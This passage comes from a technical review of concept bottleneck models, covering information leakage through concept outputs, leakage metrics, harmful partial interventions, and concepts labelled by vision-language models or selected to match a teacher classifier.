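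The extra information arises because the probability a network outputs depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance varies with the shape of the digit. The outputs for "is a 4" and "is a 5" correlated at −0.72 and −0.67 with the main direction in which the images vary. A model given only an image's position along that direction can predict parity with 86% accuracy.

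Another experiment left out a concept that the label needed. The data came from three independent random numbers, each with the concept "is positive", and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues measured the AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The true values of two concepts determine the label only when they agree, which is half the time. A quarter of the comparisons between a positive and a negative example are therefore ties, which limits the AUC to 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. A jointly trained model with annotations for only those two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two concept outputs also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

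An unnamed third output did not reliably represent the missing concept. Its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, and it sometimes carried information about the two named concepts instead. Even a model with all three concepts annotated mixed them somewhat, since each output predicted the other concepts with an AUC above 0.6. The mixing also distorted the inference layer, which made one concept look more important than it is under the true rule. Mahinpei and colleagues found similar problems with concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between concept outputs, because uncorrelated outputs can still carry information about each other.

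Rounding the concepts helped in later experiments. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with soft concept values (probabilities) achieved high accuracy on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. With rounded values, accuracy fell to nearly 0.5, as it should. It fell similarly when the researchers ran the extractor several times with random variations and averaged its rounded answers, but averaging the probabilities still allowed leakage. In principle, an average of rounded answers could leak too, because it is also a number between 0 and 1.

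Mahinpei and colleagues were less confident about rounding. They found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the space of images, can capture much about the data. But in that case the *true* values of the concepts already contain the information, and the extractor adds none. The problem is the choice of concepts, and it would not be leakage under most later definitions.

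They also found that soft values can help detect an incomplete concept list. If a model predicts the label much better from probabilities than from rounded concepts, the list probably lacks something the label depends on, and the developer can look for better concepts.

### Measuring the excess information

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In *concept-to-task leakage*, a concept's output contains more information about the label than the true concept does. In *concept-to-concept leakage*, it contains more information about another concept than the true concepts contain about each other. The comparison with the true concepts matters because a useful concept should be informative about the label, and real concepts are often related.

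They measure both with mutual information, I, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. The total uncertainty about a variable is its entropy, H. If c is a true concept, ĉ its output and y the label, the two scores are

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

A negative difference means the output is less informative than the true concept. Parisini and colleagues count this as poor learning and set the score to zero. A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts.

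For example, suppose that half of all birds have black wings and, independently, half have red eyes, and that the label depends only on eye colour. The model's eye output is definite and correct. Its wing output also depends on the eyes:

| Wing | Red eyes | Other eyes |
|---|---|---|
| black | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| not black | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Every wing output rounds to the correct value. The true wing colour contains no information about the label, but the wing output determines the label, which is 1 bit out of a possible 1, so the wing has a CTL of 1. The eye has a CTL of 0 because the true eye colour already determines the label. For the ICL, the two outputs share 1 bit. The wing output has an entropy of 2 bits because its four values are equally common, and the eye output has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 1/√(2 × 1) − 0 = 0.71.

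Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy, using three synthetic data sets. The last column shows what happens when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. It is the accuracy of a layer trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own layer when it receives them. ("Logits" are the unbounded scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities.)

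| Data | Concept outputs and λ | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Loss with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | probabilities, 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| | logits, 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | logits, 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | logits, 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Rendered shapes | probabilities, 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | probabilities, 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

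The last model seems perfect by both accuracies. Since all its rounded concepts are correct, replacing its concepts with the true values is the same as rounding them, and this alone lowers its accuracy by about two thirds. On the metrics of Bortolotti and colleagues, it would have a perfect F1(C) and F1(Y) but a low F1(β). The layer gives wrong answers for the true concepts of images that it labels correctly from unrounded concepts, whereas the errors on missing digit pairs are limited to new combinations.

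In all three pairs, the leakage scores were higher for the model that leaked more. Across many models and six versions of the data, CTL's correlation with the loss in the last column ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. Parisini and colleagues call this significant in every case, but for one data set the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual limit. They also report that both scores outperform an earlier measure, which trains extra networks to predict each concept from the others' outputs. CTL does so on all six data sets, but ICL does so on only three.

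They then used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero, and training often failed when λ was above about 10. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons.

An inference layer that is too simple for the rule increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. On one version of the rendered shapes, a linear layer could reach only 86% accuracy with the true concepts, because the rule was not linear. A model with the same kind of layer reached 99.8% with soft concepts and 85.4% with definite ones. With soft concepts, the extractor must have done part of the reasoning and passed on the result through its probabilities. Developers often choose a linear layer because people can read its weights, but here those weights would describe only the rest of the reasoning.

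### Embeddings and side channels

Some newer models have more capacity to carry the extra information. For each concept, a *concept embedding model* computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". It mixes them according to the concept's probability and passes the mixture to the inference layer. A *hybrid* model keeps one number per concept but adds a side channel of unnamed outputs.

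Neither design fits the formalism of α and β. When a user sets "wing is black" to 1 in an embedding model, the layer receives the full "present" list, which still depends on the image. Two images with the same definite concepts can therefore get different labels, so no single table β describes the layer. A side channel can also give two such images different labels.

Parisini and colleagues found that the lists in embedding models clustered by label at every setting they tried, although each concept had only two values. Stronger concept supervision made each list more informative about its own concept but also about the other concepts. Because the true concepts were independent or nearly so, almost all of the information about other concepts was leakage. The researchers conclude that embedding models are not interpretable at any setting.

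### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is not always a defect, mainly because real concept lists are almost never complete. If a list omits "scales", for example, a model may be unable to recognise reptiles, and he thinks few users would accept that loss of accuracy. He concludes that some leakage is necessary and that the aim should be to control it.

Suppose each concept's representation has two parts, one that a user overwrites when correcting the concept and a residual R that the correction doesn't change. He then calls leakage *benign* if two conditions hold. Let C be the true concepts, X the image and Y the label.

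- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual preserves everything in the image that helps to predict the label and that the true concepts leave out.
- **Localization:** what a concept adds to the prediction of the label is in the part that a correction overwrites. It adds about as much, given the residual and the other concepts' representations, as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

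The crow and raven model fails the sufficiency condition. The user overwrites its single number, so changing 0.91 to 1 removes all the information that distinguishes the birds. When the concept list is incomplete, only models with extra capacity, such as embeddings or a side channel, can have benign leakage.

To encourage it, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty, L_int, which is the label loss when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones. If corrections leave R unchanged and the layer is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is

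H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so reducing the loss increases the second term, sufficiency. Localization is harder to train for directly. He suggests it follows from simplicity bias, because using the corrected value where it already is should be easier than encoding the concept again elsewhere.

The main example is a hybrid model for the bird task with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed outputs. Trained with L_int, it identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the side channel. Its named concepts were about as accurate (AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%), and it responded better to corrections.

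He also compared the two linear inference layers by listing the five bottleneck outputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.31 of its five with the model that had no side channel. Two models without a side channel that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45. Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01. He concludes that the well-trained hybrid uses the concepts much as the other model does, and asks why people should consider only one of them interpretable.

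The comparison covers only the five largest weights, and hundreds of small weights can together outweigh them. The side channel must have a large effect, since accuracy rises by 26 percentage points, and a user can't read any of that effect from the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that explanations from any model with an incomplete list of concepts are only partial, whether the model leaks or not. That is true of explanations of why a bird belongs to a species, but if a model has no leakage, its concepts can still fully explain its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong.

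Neither model meets the definition of intended semantics, because the 22 concepts don't determine the species, so the choice between them depends on the use. The hybrid model is better for someone who wants accurate labels and the option to correct them. For formal verification, a proof based on the named concepts would have to hold for every possible value of the 500 unnamed outputs.

Espinosa Zarlenga also reports limits to these results. On an animal data set with only 9 of 85 concepts, joint models with one number per concept, even with L_int, were at first more accurate than the independent model but lost accuracy as users corrected them. He leaves aside the concern that leaked information may include misleading correlations, which he regards as a general problem of neural networks.

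### Corrections that make the label worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, accept that leakage can be benign, but they prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that his two conditions do not make corrections safe.

Suppose, for example, that a model distinguishes black-winged birds from white-winged ones, and its only named concept is "wing is black". A tenth of the photographs of each kind of bird are taken against the light, and the model gets the wing concept wrong in all of them. An unnamed output detects these photographs, and the inference layer reverses the wing concept whenever that output is on, so all labels are correct. If a user corrects the wing concept in one of these photographs, the unnamed output stays on, and the layer reverses the true value and predicts the wrong label. Correcting the concept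 in every photograph would reduce the accuracy from 100% to 90%.

Both conditions hold exactly in this example. The true wing colour determines the label, so the residual has nothing to preserve. For a given signal, the wing output contains all the information about the label, just as the true concept does. The fault is in how the layer combines the signal and the wing output.

Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can increase average loss without limit, even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Their construction uses squared error and makes a rare mistake very large, so it shows that such harm is possible under these conditions, not that it is typical. The theorem is consistent with Espinosa Zarlenga's own caveat that the response to corrections also depends on the inference layer.

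The experiments add something new, because they examine users who correct only some of the concepts. L_int trains the model for the case in which every concept is correct, but a person is unlikely to check fifty of them. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, L_mono. During training, they correct a random set of concepts, then one more, and penalise the model by

max(0, label loss after the extra correction − label loss before it).

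This penalty directly adjusts only the inference layer and the side channel, so the model can't reduce the penalty by making its named concepts worse.

They tested hybrid models on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either penalty, correcting all 50 concepts increased the loss by 0.0198 on average. With L_int, it reduced the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the model was at some stage worse than before any correction. The largest increase in loss during correction averaged 0.0054. Adding L_mono reduced that average to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%.

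The share counts any increase, however small, so it overstates the remaining problem. Label accuracy was about 78% in all three versions. The penalties raised the concepts' mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156 with L_int alone and to 0.146 with both.

Harm was greater when the chosen concepts explained less about the species. Verghese and colleagues suggest that a correction creates a combination of named concepts and unnamed outputs that the layer never received during training. They point out that this can happen even with a complete list of concepts, if a user corrects one of two related concepts and leaves the other wrong.

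## Concepts named by another model

Because annotation is expensive, many recent concept-based models take their concept labels from images collected for another purpose, or from another neural network. Developers often add the concepts *post hoc*, to a classifier that already exists:

1. They freeze the network, so that every image yields a fixed list of internal numbers, its activations.
2. For each concept, they learn a list of weights, the *concept direction*. The weighted sum of the activations is the concept's score.
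3. They train a new inference layer, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the scores.

The frozen network and the directions together form the concept extractor.

To learn a direction for "striped", a developer needs images with and without stripes. The developer can take them from an auxiliary data set such as Broden, whose images already have concept annotations, or use a vision-language model to label the task's own images. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, and the similarity between an image's list and the list for "striped" serves as the concept score. Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase, and the concept counts as present if a box's confidence exceeds a threshold. LLaVa takes an image and a question, and its "yes" or "no" becomes the label. A language model often also writes the list of concepts.

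Intended semantics is still defined relative to the true concepts, but nobody has recorded them for these images. Training uses a substitute, either the annotations of other images or the output of the vision-language model. High concept accuracy against that substitute shows only that the extractor reproduces it.

### Accurate labels from random concepts

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that bad concepts can't be detected from label accuracy, because random directions can give almost as high an accuracy as meaningful ones.

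Suppose an image has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the original classifier predicts "bird" if a₁ − a₂ is positive. Two arbitrary directions give the scores c₁ = 2a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ + a₂. A linear inference layer can compute 2c₁ − 3c₂, which equals a₁ − a₂, so it makes the same prediction as the original classifier for every image. Naming the two scores "yellow belly" and "black crown" does not change these predictions.

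The general argument assumes that the activations a lie in a flat space with m dimensions, so that a = Us for a fixed matrix U and m coordinates s. The concept scores are c = σ(Wa), where W contains K random directions and σ is a function that can be undone. If K is at least m, the inference layer

ω(c) = q(U(WU)⁺σ⁻¹(c))

first recovers the activations exactly and then applies the original classifier q. The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which undoes the multiplication by WU. If the activations lie on a curved surface instead, the number of random directions needed grows in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. The inference layer must then be flexible enough to undo the projection.

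On four image data sets, as K increased, accuracy with random directions approached that of the original network, and a linear decoder reconstructed the activations more accurately. Models with concepts from Broden, a knowledge graph or a language model were only slightly more accurate than models of the same size that used random directions.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same weakness in models that learn linear directions from a vision-language model. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the combined model can be an ordinary linear classifier. Such models reached over 85% accuracy on a set of 100 image classes with random strings as concept names, and terms from Roman law worked as well.

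To fix this, Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the extractor, and they conclude that accuracy then depends on the concept list. The step does prevent the two layers from merging. But the extractor learns to predict similarity scores that are weighted sums of the vision-language model's numbers for the image. With enough concepts, an extractor that predicts these scores well could still pass on most of the information in those numbers, whatever the concepts are called.

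They also propose checking the concept list before training. The check converts an image's similarity scores into probabilities p and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when only a few concepts respond strongly. This can identify an irrelevant list, but it can't detect wrong responses, because the entropy would also be low if "boat" responded strongly to every stretch of water.

### Directions learned from other images

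Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore evaluate the directions themselves. They call a projection *faithful* if it has the lowest expected error on the task's own images, measured against the true concepts. Faithfulness is close to concept correctness, but it doesn't allow renaming, because the concepts already have names. A faithful projection can also still make mistakes if no linear direction separates the concept well, since it only has to be the best projection available.

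One cause of unfaithfulness is a *covariate shift*: the concept means the same in both data sets, but the images look different. A direction for "striped" learned from fabrics may fail on birds. An existing theorem limits the damage:

task error ≤ auxiliary error + ½d + Ω + λ.

Here d measures how different the two sets of activations are, Ω accounts for the limited number of samples, and λ is the combined error of the best single projection for both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because the concept's meaning doesn't change. That assumption also requires that one linear direction can work for both sets.

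To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell auxiliary images from task images by their activations. If its error rate is ε, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it always succeeds, d is 2 and the theorem allows an extra concept error of 1, the largest possible for a yes-or-no concept. The estimate is then useful as a warning but guarantees nothing. Its great advantage is that it needs no concept annotations for the task.

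The estimate had a correlation of over 0.9 with the actual change in concept error between sets of artificial images. For the birds and Broden data sets, the correlation was over 0.85, but two data sets allow only four pairings, two of which pair a set with itself.

### Errors that follow a pattern

When a vision-language model labels the task's own images, the shift disappears, but the labels can be wrong. Let δ be the model's label minus the true label, and let aⱼ be one of the activations. If training has found the best fit to the supplied labels, the remaining slope of the *true* concept error is proportional to the average of δ × aⱼ. The directions are faithful if this average is zero for every activation, which can happen even when many labels are wrong.

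Suppose one activation is +1 for water and −1 for land, and 20 of 100 images have a false "boat" label. If all 20 show empty water, the average of δ × aⱼ is 0.2, and training pushes the "boat" direction towards water. If ten show water and ten show land, the average is zero, and the false labels don't push the direction towards either.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measure the average size of δ for each concept and the absolute correlation between δ and each activation. They consider the directions unfaithful if the labels are both inaccurate and have errors that correlate with activations. Both measurements require true annotations, so they can be used to study a labelling model but not to replace the annotators.

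Contrary to what they expect, random flips can be correlated with the activations. A flip can only turn "present" into "absent" or the reverse, so δ depends on the true concept. If a concept is present in half of the images and a quarter of its labels are flipped, δ and the true concept have a correlation of −0.5. An activation that tracks the concept closely would therefore correlate with the errors too. The concepts can still be correct after rounding, because an extractor trained on such labels learns to output about 0.75 for "present" and 0.25 for "absent".

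### Eight extractors on artificial images

The Elements data set contains images of geometric objects with a known shape, colour and texture. The task is to sort images of a single object into 36 classes. The table compares extractors trained on four kinds of images with true labels, and extractors trained on the task's own images with four kinds of labels. In the last column, the true rule replaces the learned inference layer.

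| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy, training labels | Concept accuracy, task | Class accuracy, learned layer | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
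| True labels, 25% of them random noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 (another vision model) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned layer is almost perfectly accurate in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the concepts are right. With Grounding DINO's labels, the true rule does little better than guessing, which would be right 1 time in 36. The learned layer must therefore have adapted to the wrong concepts, as in a joint reasoning shortcut.

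Concept accuracy is misleading in two of the rows. Grounding DINO's extractor gets 85% of the concepts right, but most concepts are absent from an image of a single object, so an extractor can score well by rarely detecting anything. Schmalwasser and colleagues observe that Grounding DINO has trouble detecting these concepts at all. In the second row, only 70% of the concepts are right, yet the true rule works almost perfectly. The threshold for counting a concept as present is probably wrong. If one object produces a weaker signal than several, "red" may stay below the threshold and still score higher than every other colour.

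Two of the other metrics are also poor guides to how these extractors rank. The first is the similarity between each learned direction and one learned from true labels on the task's images, where 1 means the directions are the same. It is 0.02 for the extractor with random noise, whose concepts are 98% correct, and 0.02 to 0.05 for the three that use vision models. Two very different directions can still give the same scores if they differ only along dimensions in which the activations never vary. The second metric is the correlation between label errors and activations, averaged over the concepts. It is lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), which Schmalwasser and colleagues take as a reason to prefer Grounding DINO, but its concepts work worst with the true rule.

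Leakage can occur even without concept errors. The extractor trained on the task's own images made none, but its learned layer still used extra information in the scores.

### Model labels compared with expert labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three vision-language models with existing annotations. It used rendered shapes with 42 concepts, celebrity faces with 39, and the bird photographs with 112. The table shows average precision and recall.

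| Labels from | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVa | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The labels are worst for the shapes, even though "red wall" and "cube" are simple concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images are too unlike the labelling models' training images. This would also explain Grounding DINO's failure on Elements. The labelling models were small even by the standards of the time, and larger ones might do better but would need more compute.

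LLaVa may have done well on birds partly because each prompt began by naming the image's class. LLaVa could have inferred a bird's features from the name of its species, which also determines the annotations.

Debole and colleagues then trained some concept bottleneck models on expert labels and others on labels from vision-language models, with the same list of concepts for all. The labels to predict were the presence of a red pill-shaped object in the scene, the celebrity's gender, and the bird's species. Each cell shows the label F1, then a disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect.

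| Concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.74 | 0.69, 0.75 |
| LLaVa | 0.54, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.39 | 0.66, 0.27 |
| CLIP, similarity used directly | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.97, 0.28 | 0.27, 0.18 |
| CLIP, learned extractor | 0.96, 0.28 | 0.99, 0.29 | 0.68, 0.19 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.21 | 0.60, 0.60 |

On faces, every model that used a vision-language model predicted the label at least as well as the model trained on expert labels, but its concepts were much more entangled. Only the bird model trained on Grounding DINO's labels, which were the most accurate, came close to the expert-trained model in disentanglement.

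The concept AUC scores support the same conclusion but are hard to interpret. Several are far below 0.5, the level of chance, and one is 0.17. Reversing that extractor's outputs would give a good score of 0.83, so the metric may not have been computed in the usual way.

LLaVa's prompt named the class, which may also have affected the results on the face images. If the prompt identifies the person as a man, the answers about moustaches and lipstick can depend on that label instead of the picture. The model trained on these answers had a leakage score of 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.41 for the expert version. But Grounding DINO's model scored 0.92, so the prompt is probably not the only cause.

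The original versions of these methods used 370 to over 2,000 concepts for the birds instead of 112. Language models wrote these longer lists, which included "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". Debole and colleagues suggest that longer lists raise label accuracy because they preserve more information about the image, even if the concepts are meaningless. The results with random directions support this. Debole and colleagues evaluate only the concepts and leave the quality of the inference layer to future work.

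### Agreement with a teacher

Some methods dispense with concept labels altogether. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, select concepts according to how well they explain the predictions of an existing classifier, the teacher:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few active features, supplies a pool of thousands of unnamed candidates.
2. The method fits the features selected so far to the teacher's outputs. The remaining differences form the residual R.
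3. It looks at the images with the largest residuals, and at the regions that matter to the teacher but not yet to the new model. Features active in those regions form a shortlist.
4. It adds the feature j with the highest score ‖cⱼᵀR‖/‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists the feature's values over all images, and repeats the process.

The method uses the teacher's behaviour in place of the true concepts, and people or an automated system name the selected features only at the end. On six image data sets, the resulting models matched the teacher's accuracy or came within about two percentage points of it. In most cases they used far fewer concepts than other methods that need no annotations.

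Such a model can be faithful to its teacher without being correct. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck reproduces any shortcut the teacher relies on. Suppose the teacher is the driving model that stops only for red lights. Once the selection includes a feature for red lights, the residual and the scores of all other features are zero, so the method would never add "pedestrian", even if the pool contained a perfect feature for it. The final inference layer trains on the true labels, but this doesn't help if every pedestrian in the training data stands at a red light.

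An experiment with medical abstracts shows how much the teacher matters. The teacher, a language model without special training, classified the sentences with a balanced accuracy of only 28%. The selected concepts reached 44%, but a linear layer using the whole pool reached 71%. The pool therefore contained much more useful information than the selected concepts captured, although the linear layer also used thousands of features instead of about 23.

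Stammer and colleagues argue that a person can review a few dozen concepts but not thousands. A reviewer may also notice a correctly named feature that shouldn't influence the label, such as a watermark. Relying on it would be a failure of reasoning fidelity, and the reviewer needs to know the task to recognise that.

### Concepts with pictures

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, let the reviewer inspect example pictures for each concept as well as its name. Their model cuts the image into parts, such as single digits or objects. It compares each part with a set of learned example pictures, called prototypes, and gives the part the concepts of the most similar one. An ordinary inference layer then predicts the label. Training still requires concept labels, from people or from a vision-language model.

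Each prototype has a row in a *concept alignment table*, which shows its picture next to its concepts. A concept is defined by all the pictures marked with it. For example, "digit 3" is active if some part of the image looks like one of the pictures marked "digit 3". To keep each picture faithful to its prototype, the model replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real image halfway through training. It also recomputes each prototype's internal numbers from its picture, so they can't contain anything the picture doesn't show.

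This helps to check whether concepts are correct. If a model merged 2 and 8, the table would show pictures of both digits with the same concept. A reviewer can also correct the table. Colamonaco and colleagues trained models on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, which produced prototypes with the wrong names. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their names raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Accuracy was close to that of an ordinary bottleneck model on digits and birds, but concept accuracy was lower on faces (78.5% against 81.3%).

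The check is incomplete because the table shows the prototypes but not which images the model will match to them. A learned network determines what counts as looking like a prototype, so the model can match a carelessly written 8 to a picture of a 3 even when every row is correct. Measuring how often this happens requires annotated test images.

The alignment table contains nothing about the inference layer. If a prototype model had the same fault as the one-error model for three-digit parity, the table would still show a 0, a 1 and a 2 with the right names. A reviewer would approve every row, but the model would mislabel a 0 followed by a 1.

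Once someone has noticed such an error, the pictures can help locate it, because they show whether the model read the digits correctly. They also make the inference layer easier to test. The model passes on only definite concept values, and once a reviewer has confirmed the names, translating the true concepts into the model's symbols requires no matching algorithm.
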